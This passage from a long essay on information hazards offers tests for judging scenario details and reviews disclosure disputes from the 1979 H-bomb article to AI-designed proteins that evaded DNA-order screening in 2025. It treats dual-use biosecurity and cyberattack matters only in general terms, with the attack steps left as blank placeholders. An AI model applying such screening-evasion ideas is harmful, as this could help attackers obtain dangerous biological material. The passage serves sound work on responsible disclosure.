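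The register's likelihood scale suits rare events better than RAND's grid does. Its five bands are below 0.2 per cent, 0.2 to 1 per cent, 1 to 5 per cent, 5 to 25 per cent, and above 25 per cent, so chances of 0.01 and 1 per cent would fall in different bands. The government estimates the chance of an attack over two years and the chance of an accident or natural disaster over five, because malicious threats change faster.

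### Three tests for a sentence

A writer can turn all this advice into three tests:

1. The *need test* asks whether the reader needs an item to understand or reduce the risk.
2. The *use test* asks whether the item helps someone choose, obtain, make, sequence, troubleshoot, deliver or conceal a means of harm.
3. The *combination test* asks whether items that are harmless separately become harmful together.

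The answer to the need test depends on the audience. One of the 11 biosecurity specialists in *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, asks similar questions before sharing anything, such as whether sharing it is necessary to inspire action, whether the recipient can take that action, and whether they can be discreet. The same specialist warns against sharing information to look clever or important.

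The use test follows from the definition of operational detail, and both RAND's framework and the Forum's tiers restrict the kind of information that fails it. Applied too literally, the test would rule out every explanation, because any account of cause and effect puts events in order and so helps a little with sequencing. It makes more sense to judge an item by its uplift, meaning whether it would save a hostile reader any real work.

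The combination test is the easiest to forget, because a writer who checks one sentence at a time will never notice a failure. The first question on RAND's form, whether a project could amplify an existing hazard, is similar. A writer has to apply the combination test to the finished piece, including its links, pictures and captions, and ideally to earlier articles on the same subject.

Writers can cut items that nobody in the audience needs. Items that some people need but that would also help an attacker are harder to handle, and tiered disclosure is meant for these.

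### A payment network in four versions

Suppose a journalist is writing a scenario about the failure of a payment network for a national newspaper. The network and events are invented, and square brackets stand for details a real draft might contain. Each version keeps the previous version's sentences and adds more.

The first version describes only the outcome:

> (1) A national payment network fails, and for three weeks nobody can use a card or receive wages. (2) Pharmacies and food shops cannot restock, and thousands of people die.

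The second version adds the mechanism:

> (3) An intruder had damaged the network's payment records. (4) An AI system copied every change to the backup automatically, so it copied the damage too. (5) The company kept no older copy that the AI system could not alter. (6) Its staff had never practised handling payments without the system.

The third version adds facts about the real world, all of them already public:

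> (7) The network in this story is [real network]. (8) [Real network] buys its copying software from [supplier]. (9) A public audit found that many of [supplier]'s customers had not installed a fix for [component]. (10) [Real network] has the fewest engineers on duty at [time].

The fourth version adds instructions:

> (11) Get [tool] from [source] and adapt it by making [change]. (12) Send it in through [route], and complete [step] before starting [other step]. (13) If [problem] comes up, switch to [alternative]. (14) Hide the damage from the engineers by [method].

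For a newspaper reader, the three tests give these results:

| Sentences | Need test | Use test | Combination test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 7 and 8 | First failure at sentence 7 | Pass | Pass |
| 9 | Fail | Pass | First failure, with 7 and 8 |
| 10 | Fail | First failure | Fail |
| 11 to 14 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The outcome version passes every test but is still a poor warning. Readers learn that something terrible could happen, but not what to ask of the company or the government. The tests help a writer find what to remove but not what explanation is missing, so a writer who relies on them alone will tend to publish too little.

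Sentences 4 to 6 give the explanation, and each points to something the company could change. It could make the AI system wait for a person's approval, keep an older copy out of the system's reach, and rehearse a failure. A hostile reader learns from sentence 4 that damage can spread to a backup, but this is a familiar problem with automatic copying, and the reader would still have to do all the work of an attack.

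Sentence 3 is harder to decide. The journalist could keep the intruder or use a faulty software update instead, and either choice seems defensible. With the update, the same three remedies would apply, and nobody looking for ideas would find an attacker to copy. But readers would not learn that someone might do this on purpose, which matters if the article is meant to persuade the company to spend more on security.

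Sentence 7 is the first to fail the need test. Readers can understand the disaster without the name of a real payment network, and including it adds an accusation that the scenario does not support. The sentence passes the use test even though it identifies a target, because it hardly helps an attacker, who could find the name of a country's main payment network in a few minutes.

Sentence 9 fails the combination test because a reader who has all three sentences knows of a real network that may have an unrepaired weakness, and roughly where the weakness is. A cautious editor who checked each fact separately would have found that it was already in print. Sentence 8 might come from the supplier's own advertising, and sentence 9 is useful to every customer of the supplier and does not identify which of them are at fault.

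Sentence 10 fails the use test on its own, because an attacker could learn from it when to act. The four instructions cover the rest of the list. Sentence 11 helps with obtaining and making a tool, 12 with delivery and sequence, 13 with troubleshooting, and 14 with concealment. Cutting only some of them would not be enough, since any one left in could be the piece an attacker lacked.

The journalist should publish the first six sentences. The network's operator and its regulator may badly need sentences 8 to 10, so the journalist should pass them on privately. The Forum's brief would treat a specific weakness in an AI model in much the same way. Sentence 9 may become safe to publish once the operator has installed the repair, but sentence 10 will be useful to attackers as long as the company keeps the same shifts. A journalist has no reason to work out what belongs in the brackets in sentences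 11 to 14.

The results would differ for another audience. The network's own engineers need sentences 8 to 10, and the team that tests its defences may need some of what the fourth version would contain. A novelist could use the first six sentences freely and make up a convincing name for the network.

### Where the documents disagree

The documents differ most on what to do when nobody is sure whether information is safe to share. The Forum calls its tiers "precautionary" and would share information more widely only with high confidence that this is safe. Navaie starts from openness and requires researchers to justify each restriction. If they cannot complete the justification, that is a reason to refuse the restriction. The British government also claims to start from openness, but only for material it has not judged highly sensitive. The starting point makes no difference for sentence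 4 of the payment scenario, but it would probably matter for sentence 9, because reasonable editors could disagree about it.

Experts also disagree about whether defenders need details of specific threats at all. Bakerlee and Alexanian argue that the best response to many biological threats is a general defence, such as cleaner indoor air, which people would want anyway. They say they have been able to set priorities using mostly historical examples. Two of the experts interviewed by 80,000 Hours had the opposite experience. One had trouble even defining the problem because colleagues would not describe it. The other said it is very hard to set priorities without a detailed picture of the job, especially for junior staff, who know less.

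Both sides may be right, because different people need different amounts of detail. Someone can choose between cleaner air and better masks without knowing how a particular weapon works, but someone designing a test for that weapon needs to know. In the payment scenario, a government can require a separate copy of the records without knowing the name of any supplier, because the copy protects against many kinds of damage. The engineer who has to repair a component needs to know which component it is.

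Another expert gave an example of secrecy that keeps information from defenders. Companies that make DNA to order have to identify and stop dangerous orders, but the government gives them only some of the sequences that worry it. The expert thought this was probably the best argument against the whole idea of information hazards.

The experts were just as divided about whether public discussion inspires attackers. One thought that even admitting a harm is possible could be dangerous, and wanted public disclosure only when it was absolutely necessary to reach the intended audience. A second replied, in effect, that exciting stories do more damage than dull facts, because a story about a weapon anyone could build in a garage attracts dangerous people, while an honest account of the expense, the delays and the likelihood of getting caught puts them off.

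A third expert thought that anyone able to exploit a theoretical possibility would already have read about it, and that other readers could not do much with it. This expert overlooked the "Goldilocks zone" that Shevlane and Dafoe described.

Describing the obstacles makes a scenario less inspiring and more accurate, but the description has to stay general. A sentence like "Most attempts would fail, and the police would probably notice" discourages people, while a list of exactly what goes wrong and when is close to a troubleshooting guide and would fail the use test.

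The documents also disagree about how much to trust vetted experts. The Forum's middle tier relies on these experts sharing information without leaking it. Bakerlee and Alexanian generally discourage even small, careful groups from thinking up attacks, partly because vetting people is hard and some vetted insiders have turned out to be traitors or reckless. An expert whom Atanda and colleagues consulted added that information is very difficult to control after it has been given to a government. These are good reasons to keep the middle tier small, but weaker reasons to abolish it, since the likely alternatives are publishing the information or telling nobody who could act on it.

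Bakerlee and Alexanian also answer the excuse that someone else will publish anyway. They argue that Darwin thought of natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did, and that a delay of that length could be valuable. Darwin's case shows that an idea can stay unpublished for a long time, but a writer can't infer from it whether their own idea will.

### Who checks the person who withholds

All these rules rely on somebody's judgement about what other people should not see. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours thought a few people in biosecurity had used worries about information hazards to gain a great deal of power. The expert liked most of them but did not trust their reasoning when nobody could check it, having seen them make too many mistakes on subjects where outsiders could. The expert said their threat models probably contained serious errors that secrecy made impossible to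 find.

The documents vary in how far they deal with this problem.

| Document | Who decides what to withhold | Who can challenge the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's tiers | Whoever reports the test | The brief sets up no appeal |
| RAND's framework | The centre's leadership, working with the researchers | A review board with outside experts advises when the leadership calls on it |
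| Guidance for newcomers | Each person, after consulting more experienced colleagues | Anyone in the discussion can interrupt |
| Navaie's code | A committee with at least one independent member | Outsiders can appeal to a new committee |
| UK National Risk Register | The government | Outside experts review the risks, but the guide gives them no say over omissions |

RAND's board has expertise, but the leadership decides when to convene it and can ignore its advice, and all decisions stay inside the centre. Atanda and colleagues concede that self-regulation can fall short. They suggest that institutions consider publishing anonymous summaries of past cases, which would at least let outsiders see whether the decisions follow a pattern.

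Navaie goes furthest in making people who withhold information explain themselves. The committee has to complete and sign a form with five parts. For the details that the journalist removed from the payment scenario, it might look like this:

| Part of the form | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Who could misuse the information, how, and on what scale | Criminals or a hostile state could use it to choose a network and a time to attack |
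| How plausible and how serious the harm is | Plausible until the operator installs the repair; the damage could be national |
| Whether other measures would reduce the risk | An invented network would give readers the same explanation |
| Level of disclosure | Public, with sentences 7 to 10 removed |
| When to reconsider | When the operator confirms the repair |

The form stays private, but the committee publishes a log entry that gives the level of disclosure, the date or condition for reconsidering, the kinds of material withheld and the names of the members who signed. Navaie wants the members named because people tend to reason more carefully when their reputations are at stake, and because critics then know whom to argue with.

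The log can itself create an attention hazard. An attacker who saw the entry "Withheld: details of a real network's software supplier and night shifts" would know where to look. "Withheld: details about a real company" is safer but gives a critic much less to challenge. Bakerlee and Alexanian suggest that someone worried about where a conversation is heading may do better to change the subject without explaining why. That is good advice for a study group, but a large company that did the same with its safety research could hide anything.

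The log therefore makes most sense for organisations that publish regularly and have something to gain from silence. For a single article, a private note to the editor would usually be enough.

Outsiders can challenge a restriction on the grounds that it is too broad or lacks support, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the date for reconsidering has passed. A new committee then reviews the case, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the original decision. A committee of three therefore needs at least two new members, but the third may be defending an earlier vote. The critic must argue without seeing the withheld material, but someone new does see it, which the other documents don't guarantee.

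The code is weaker inside companies, because the company's own safety team can take the place of the outside expert if the relevant knowledge is a trade secret. Navaie limits this by requiring a named external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. Claims that someone will use to justify releasing a system or setting policy need review by a permanent committee that keeps written minutes.

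Several of these documents let people withhold information for commercial reasons as well as for safety. The Forum keeps training data private partly to protect the companies that own it, and Navaie's levels of disclosure also cover commercial confidentiality. The UK government gave national security and commercial confidentiality as examples of reasons for leaving information out of an earlier risk register. These reasons may all be legitimate, but a reader who finds a gap cannot tell whether the information was withheld for safety or for commercial reasons. Publishers could easily solve this by stating which reason applies.

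Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted more separation between companies and the organisations that check them. They thought an organisation should not sell services to an AI developer and later audit it. Some wanted developers to produce the basic risk models and outside evaluators to test them with independent information. The report also lists random assignment of evaluators as a research topic, since a company that picks its own evaluator can pick a lenient one.

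Participants also worried that a company could face lawsuits or a damaged reputation if it describes a dangerous scenario before it has a remedy. This gives companies a strong reason to say nothing. Legal protection for honest reports, known as a *safe harbour*, could reduce their fear of speaking up. Participants also suggested NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model for an independent body that could receive reports from companies reluctant to tell a regulator.

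Most people who write catastrophe scenarios will never have a committee, a log or a safe harbour. A freelance journalist can still follow the easiest parts of these procedures by asking one knowledgeable person with no stake in the article to read the full draft, noting why each detail was removed, and setting a date to review the decision.

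## Disputes over publishing dangerous research

In February 1979 the American political magazine *The Progressive* sent the US Department of Energy a draft article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. The managing editor wanted the department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, to check the technical facts. Officials answered that parts of the article were secret and that printing them would break the law.

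### The hydrogen bomb article, 1979

Morland had no security clearance and had worked from interviews and published material. He and his editors believed that nuclear secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security and kept them out of decisions about weapons. Officials objected only to the technical passages and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused and announced that it would publish unless a court intervened, so the government sued.

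In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), federal judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction that banned publication until the court could decide the case. Warren knew of no earlier ban of this kind in American history.

Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes heavy industry and a large team of scientists. But he worried that it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. Such a country would be in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", able to use the idea but not yet able to discover it.

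The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public. Warren disagreed because he found ideas in it that appeared nowhere else in print. He added that it took expertise to pick the relevant facts out of scattered sources and put them together, which is the reasoning behind the combination test. He also applied something like the need test, finding "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" to debate nuclear policy.

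Warren decided the case on a "disparity of risk". If the court wrongly silenced the magazine, a later court could correct the mistake, but nobody could reverse a nuclear war. The argument is strong for hydrogen bombs, but on its own it would justify banning almost anything with a terrible enough imagined outcome. It also depends on how much the publication raises the chance of that outcome, which Warren did not estimate.

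The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a group that then counted half of America's Nobel laureates as members, opposed publication but wanted the two sides to settle out of court. It predicted similar disputes over other technologies, such as genetic engineering. Warren took up the suggestion and offered mediation by a panel that would include two weapons scientists and two people from the media, but the mediation never took place.

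The ban lasted about six months. *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, describes how it ended. Physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it anyway. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, set out the secret in a letter to another senator. After a newspaper published that letter too, the government gave up, and Morland's article appeared in November 1979.

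The lawsuit may have revealed more than the article would have. Warren wrote in the ruling that public sources suggested several possible designs, none of which correctly described the American one. Readers could infer that Morland's design, until then one amateur's guess, was roughly right. The Argonne physicists had complained about this kind of official confirmation. In *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of a history of the subject, Wilson (2021) also raises the possibility that the government leaked the secret by trying to suppress it.

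FAS's *Twenty Years After* (1999) describes the article as conceptual, with some errors. Experts still dispute whether any other country has built a hydrogen bomb since 1979, so the rapid spread that officials feared did not happen. Morland credited the article with helping the anti-nuclear movement of the following years, but the movement had other causes, and an author is not the best judge of his own article's influence.

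When a physicist published a personal history of the hydrogen bomb in 2015, the Department of Energy objected to some of the text but did not try to stop publication. According to FAS's *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015), a newspaper story about the disagreement turned the book into a bestseller.

### Al-Qaeda's message of 1999

Warnings about a weapon can bring it to the attention of the people they are meant to guard against. The best-known direct evidence for this attention hazard is a message from April 1999 in which al-Zawahiri credited the enemy's repeated warnings with bringing biological weapons to al-Qaeda's notice.

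The message shows that at least one leader of a group planning mass violence believed that public warnings had changed what the group was interested in. It is good evidence because it was private, whereas a public boast might have been meant to frighten people.

The message does not show which warnings had that effect, because al-Zawahiri named no speech, article or scenario. It therefore can't be used to judge whether a careful mechanism-level description is as risky as an official saying on television that such weapons are easy to make. Al-Zawahiri was also promoting a new project, and the enemy's fear was a convenient argument for it. The group might have come across the idea later without help. Its programme failed, so the message is evidence of interest but provides very little evidence about whether warnings lead to attacks.

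Lewis and colleagues write that American concern over bioterrorism "prompted" al-Qaeda to begin its programme, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The message also doesn't show how the same warnings affected defenders, who may have used them to prepare. It is therefore poor support for never mentioning the danger.

### The milk paper, 2005

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled a terrorist attack on the US milk supply. They wanted to publish the whole analysis so that government and industry would protect the supply better, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish it on 25 May. The US health department then called the paper a "road map for terrorists" (FAS 2005) and asked the journal to withdraw it.

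Wein had good reason to be surprised by the objection. CBS News reported that he had met the previous autumn with people from the dairy industry and officials from the health department, the White House and the Department of Homeland Security. A health department official then asked for the paper. Wein sent it, heard nothing back, and took the silence as consent. He still thought the journal was right to pause and listen when the objection finally came.

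The National Academy of Sciences, which publishes the journal, made the decision and released the paper after about five weeks without substantive changes. Check (2005), in *Bioterror paper gets online*, gives the reasons. The Academy's president, Bruce Alberts, argued that open analysis of terrorism can make a country safer, and he and the authors said that much of the information was already easy to find. Wein added that publication lets the public press slow-moving officials to act, and complained that the food industry still focused on accidents and hardly considered deliberate attacks.

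The defence that the facts were already public is as weak here as it was in 1979, because the model combined scattered facts. Wein's argument about pressure is stronger, because by his account a private briefing had already changed little.

Some scientists who had seen the paper disliked both positions. They told FAS that the paper's assumptions were alarmist and unsupported, and that the right response was a rebuttal. If they were right, suppressing the paper would have preserved its frightening reputation, because only publication would let other specialists find out that the danger was exaggerated. But a public rebuttal of an attack model has to discuss which of its numbers are wrong, and a hostile reader could learn from that too.

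No such attack is publicly known to have happened since, which is consistent with both positions. Alberts could say the paper was harmless or even protective, and the health department could say the country was lucky.

The journal had followed the security procedure that it and many others adopted in 2003. Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, thought the dispute showed that the procedure was inadequate and that editors needed real guidelines. A new government panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), was due to meet for the first time on 30 June, and Alberts suggested that it study the milk paper.

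### Two bird-flu papers, 2011 to 2012

The board's most famous case came six years later and concerned two studies of whether H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands submitted its study to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in the United States and Japan submitted its study to *Nature*. The virus did not spread from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it.

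Supporters of full publication said health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Opponents feared somebody would repeat the experiments, and some thought nobody should have done the work at all. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to print the general conclusions and leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board could only advise, as Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, and had no legal power to stop or change either paper.

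The advice depended on someone giving the missing details privately to the scientists and health officials who needed them, but nobody had a system for doing so. Experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that such a system could not be built quickly. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) mentions American and Dutch export rules on sensitive information as one obstacle. *One Study, Two Paths* recounts that 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries then called for full publication.

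The board met again on 29 and 30 March and changed its mind after considering revised manuscripts, new unpublished data and a classified security briefing.

| Paper | Advice in December 2011 | Advice in March 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Kawaoka's, for *Nature* | Publish without key details (unanimous) | Publish in full (unanimous) |
| Fouchier's, for *Science* | Publish without key details (unanimous) | Publish the data, methods and conclusions after some clarifications (12 to 6) |

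NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains why its members disagreed about Fouchier's paper. The majority thought that the revised text would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term, that it might improve the monitoring of flu viruses, and that withholding it could damage the international cooperation that pandemic preparation depends on. The minority thought that the paper would directly enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted the benefits, because viruses in nature might change differently from viruses in a laboratory, so officials watching for the published changes could miss the ones that mattered, and because existing monitoring was too slow to catch a fast-spreading virus before it escaped.

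Even the majority advised keeping certain further information out of Fouchier's paper, so "full publication" is a slightly misleading label for what the board recommended.

The board's official explanation for its reversal is that the facts had changed, since the authors had clarified their results, not that its first advice had been too cautious. Ken Berns, one of its members, also told *One Study, Two Paths* that the board "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international way to pass on the details and no agency would take on the job. If Berns was right, the outcome reflects the lack of a system for sharing the details selectively more than any judgment about whether they were dangerous.

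A third explanation came from Michael Osterholm, who had voted with the minority. In a leaked letter, he accused government officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to obtain a reversal. CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study* quotes another dissenter, David Relman, calling the issues in the letter "legitimate and deserving of serious attention". Both men had lost the vote, which is a reason for some caution, but the government had a real conflict of interest. It had paid for the research, and the director of the institute that funded it was a non-voting member of the board.

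The health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused either paper.

The dispute had more effect on later research than on the two papers. Flu researchers had agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. A new federal policy, issued during the March meeting, required funding agencies to look for dangerous uses before they paid for a project. Epstein notes that it would have flagged both bird-flu studies. Stricter conditions for funding this kind of flu research followed in 2013. Among other things, the virus had to be one that could plausibly arise in nature, and there had to be no safer way to answer the same question. These rules and the ones that replaced them up to 2024 covered only government-funded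 research, so privately funded laboratories could ignore them.

In *H5N1*, a retired judge's account of the affair, Ehrlich (2014) blames much of the trouble on timing. Funders could have recognised the problem when they first read the proposals, but the question reached the board only when the papers were nearly ready to print. The board then had to work in secret, so outsiders who had not read the manuscripts relied on guesses and inaccurate leaks, which members could not correct because they had promised confidentiality. Ehrlich wanted an independent presidential commission to take over, with limits on how much an agency could take part in discussing a project it had funded.

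### A toxin sequence, 2013

In 2013 the discoverers of an apparently new type of botulinum toxin volunteered to withhold its genetic sequence, unlike the bird-flu authors, who had to be asked to withhold information. They reported that existing antitoxins did not work against the toxin, and asked the journal for permission to publish without depositing the sequence in a public database, normally a condition of publication. The journal agreed on the grounds that no treatment existed yet.

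The motive for withholding the sequence is hard to fault, but Lewis and colleagues point out that the secrecy also kept most other laboratories from working on a treatment. Because the sequence would stay hidden until there was a treatment, the secrecy tended to prolong itself.

Other laboratories later received samples of the bacterium, and their tests contradicted the original reports: the toxin was less distinctive than the discoverers had thought, and an existing antitoxin worked against it. This took about two years. During that time, health officials had reason to believe the toxin was untreatable, and anyone developing a new antitoxin for it was doing unnecessary work. Nobody is known to have been harmed by the delay, but in an outbreak, doctors might not have tried a treatment that would have helped.

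A scientist who commented on the new tests accepted that researchers should limit the danger from such work, but insisted that they also have a duty to let others counter it. The scientist also called it unethical to hold back competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons. The problem arises even if the discoverers have none of these motives, because a laboratory that withholds a sequence for safety also keeps the field to itself, and outsiders cannot tell how much that advantage matters to it.

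Lewis and colleagues think the benefits of at least limited disclosure outweighed the risks here, since the worst plausible result was a small-scale act of terror and a terrorist would have needed considerable skill to use the sequence. They are more cautious about a 2001 Australian study of a mouse virus, which had worrying implications for smallpox vaccines and so for a much larger disaster. But that study may also have done more good, as some experts credit it with showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough and with encouraging work on drugs against smallpox.

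The two cases suggest that the size of the possible disaster is, by itself, a poor guide to whether research should be published. The mouse study risked the greater disaster but perhaps had the larger benefit. The narrower problem in 2013 was that the discoverers withheld the one item others needed to check the alarming claim and had no quick way to share it with people who could be trusted.

### Horsepox, 2018

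In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published the horsepox research that Esvelt and DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall had been arguing about. A team at the University of Alberta, led by David Evans, had synthesised the virus, which is a relative of the smallpox virus. The team wanted to publish the work as a step towards a safer smallpox vaccine, and a drug company that hoped to develop one had supported it. Critics thought the paper would be more useful to someone trying to make the smallpox virus.

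Journal editors had to decide, one after another, whether to publish the paper. *Science* rejected it, judging that it did not contain enough new biology to justify the burden of a security review. A second leading journal also declined. At *PLOS ONE*, a committee on research with dangerous uses agreed unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks.

This looks like the unilateralist's curse, since an author needs only one willing journal. But it is an imperfect example, because *Science* had not quite judged the paper too dangerous. Its editors weighed a modest scientific gain against a lot of work, and a journal that demanded less novelty could reach the opposite conclusion without being any less careful about safety.

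Much of what the editors might have wanted to contain was already public when they made their decision. Evans had described the experiment at a World Health Organization meeting in 2016, and the press reported it widely in July 2017. Any attention hazard had arisen by then, and rejecting the paper could have withheld only the methods.

The benefit has so far been smaller than hoped. When mpox, a related disease, spread around the world in 2022, health authorities relied mainly on a vaccine that American regulators had licensed in 2019 and that was developed independently of the horsepox work. The company may still succeed, as vaccines often take more than a decade to develop. The feared harm has not appeared either, but it would be harder to detect. Outsiders can follow a vaccine's progress through trials and licensing, whereas someone who had learned something dangerous from the paper would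 be unlikely to announce it.

### A drug-discovery model, 2022

Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used an AI model to propose new medicines. The model normally avoided toxic molecules, but for a conference on security threats organised by a Swiss government laboratory, the researchers made it look for them. It proposed a large number, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers described the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022.

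The researchers largely decided for themselves what to disclose. They reported that designing the molecules was possible and how easy they had found it, but withheld the molecules and some details of their method. They did not make any of the molecules. They admitted that in years of designing drugs they had never seriously thought about misuse, and that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to produce them again.

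The article was a useful warning to other drug designers, because those who had overlooked the danger could now restrict access to their models. But it also reached everyone else, and withholding the list of molecules did not reduce the idea hazard. The article also stressed how easy the exercise had been, repeating the mistake that the al-Qaeda message is usually cited as a warning against.

The article may not have added much danger. A molecule on a computer is a long way from a weapon, and anyone able to make an unfamiliar poison could presumably make a familiar one. A sceptic might therefore say that the experiment was more alarming than important. Outsiders cannot settle the question by examining the molecules, because the article leaves them out, just as the toxin sequence was left out in 2013. This was probably the right decision, since a list of candidate poisons has few honest uses,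 but it means readers have to take the model's predictions of toxicity largely on trust.

### DNA-order screening, 2025

Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences, so an order that looks unfamiliar enough may get through. Researchers at Microsoft and several partners tested whether AI tools for designing proteins could produce sequences that evade this screening. Some screening software missed altered versions of dangerous proteins, and the researchers worked with its developers on repairs before telling the public. The repairs helped a great deal, but the software still missed some altered versions. *Science* published the study in October 2025.

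The researchers faced a problem that the bird-flu board had failed to solve. Screening companies and other scientists needed the data and code to check the results and improve the software, but the same material could help someone evade screening. This time there was a place to deposit the sensitive material, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva. The researchers deposited it there, and *Science* agreed to publish the paper on those terms.

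Microsoft has described how an application works:

1. The applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate researcher with a relevant purpose.
3. The committee considers the request according to the material's level of hazard. The levels run from low-risk summaries, through sensitive technical data, to the software that would be most dangerous in the wrong hands.
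4. A successful applicant signs an agreement on use, which includes a promise not to pass the material on, and then receives it.

The arrangement also lets IBBIS release material openly once it is no longer dangerous, and provides for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave money to keep the store running. The 2012 plan failed for lack of an agency to do this kind of work.

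Deciding what to put in the store was harder than building it. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer that took part in the project, described the review of an early report on the project's results at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). Reviewers disagreed widely, depending on their personal tolerance for risk. The most cautious had the most influence, because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. Each reviewer therefore had something close to a veto, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse.

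Better evidence could not easily have settled the disagreements because, as Diggans said, nobody can make the redesigned proteins in a laboratory to find out whether they would be excellent weapons. Diggans wanted a shared vocabulary for information hazards and firmer norms about which ones are serious. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds AI models of proteins, said that outside reviewers of one of its models agreed without much trouble after the company asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks. The two reviews concerned different things, so the comparison is rough, but the wording of the question may matter as much as the choice of reviewers.

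Managed access also has drawbacks. An honest scientist at an unknown institution will find it harder to look legitimate than one at a famous university, and several speakers at the workshop worried about fairness to people with fewer resources. Microsoft could pay for managed access, but Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, warned that such systems are expensive and that independent academics and small companies cannot pay for them. It would help to know how many people apply to IBBIS, how many it refuses and how long applicants wait, since a slow or timid committee would repeat the trouble of 2013.

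### What famous cases leave out

Most of the contested material became public, and the clearest attempt to withhold something, in 2013, was meant to guard against a danger that turned out to be exaggerated. These disputes may suggest that secrecy usually fails, but counting them is not enough to show that it does.

Successful secrecy leaves little evidence to measure. In 1950 the US Atomic Energy Commission persuaded *Scientific American* to change an article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed. The change may have slowed somebody down, but no historian could show that a country failed to build a bomb because its physicists had not read the original version. Less public cases leave no record. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who threw away their virus stocks after a surprising and possibly dangerous result, and told nobody.

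Famous disputes also overrepresent one kind of failure, in which someone objects late and in public, when secrecy works worst. *Why Has Not There been More Research of Concern?* treats the bird-flu dispute as an exceptional case, and *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* finds that editors faced with similar papers have almost always published in full. The sources for a chapter like this one would not cover an author who cut a paragraph after talking to a colleague, or an attacker who quietly learned something from a paper that nobody questioned.

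A single case also cannot show what would have happened otherwise. The 20 years without an attack after the milk paper are weak evidence that publishing it was safe, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the yearly chance of such an attack was 0.5 per cent without the paper and that publication doubled it to 1 per cent. The probability of 20 years without an attack would be 0.995 to the 20th power, or about 90 per cent, without the paper, and 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82 per cent, with it. Two decades without an attack would therefore be nearly as likely if publication had doubled the risk as if it had had no effect.

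## Experiments and statistics on what detail does to readers and models

Mass-casualty attacks are too rare for anyone to measure how a publication affects their number. Suicides are far more common, and since the 1970s researchers have tracked what happens after newspapers report one. Suicide reporting is therefore the best-measured case of what happens after the media describe a way of causing harm.

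### News reports of suicide

In *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, a 2020 review in the medical journal *BMJ*, Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues pooled studies that compared suicide rates before and after news coverage.

| Coverage | What the studies counted | Change | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 13% more | 8% to 18% more | 14 |
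| A celebrity's suicide, with the method reported | Suicides by the same method | 30% more | 18% to 44% more | 11 |
| Suicide in general | All suicides, for each extra article | 0.2% more | 0.3% fewer to 0.8% more | 5 |

The celebrity studies typically followed deaths for four weeks. In Britain, where 542 people a month died by suicide in 2018, a 13 per cent rise would mean about 70 extra deaths, according to the University of Bristol.

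The 30 per cent figure does not measure the harm done by printing the method, because the studies did not compare reports that gave the method with reports that left it out. Some of the people counted in that figure might also have died anyway, by another method, but switching cannot be the whole explanation because total deaths rose too.

Suppose that 100 people a month die by suicide, 25 of them by the method a celebrity then uses. A 13 per cent rise in all suicides would add 13 deaths, and a 30 per cent rise in suicides by that method would account for 7.5 of them. Information about the method cannot easily explain the other 5.5. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest that readers may also identify with the dead person, or come to see suicide as an acceptable response to trouble. The rise was larger after the deaths of entertainers (17 per cent) than of other celebrities (8 per cent),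 which fits the identification explanation.

Before-and-after studies cannot prove that the coverage caused the deaths. The results also varied considerably. Studies that found no effect seem to be missing from the evidence behind the 13 per cent figure, though the researchers found no such gap for the 30 per cent figure.

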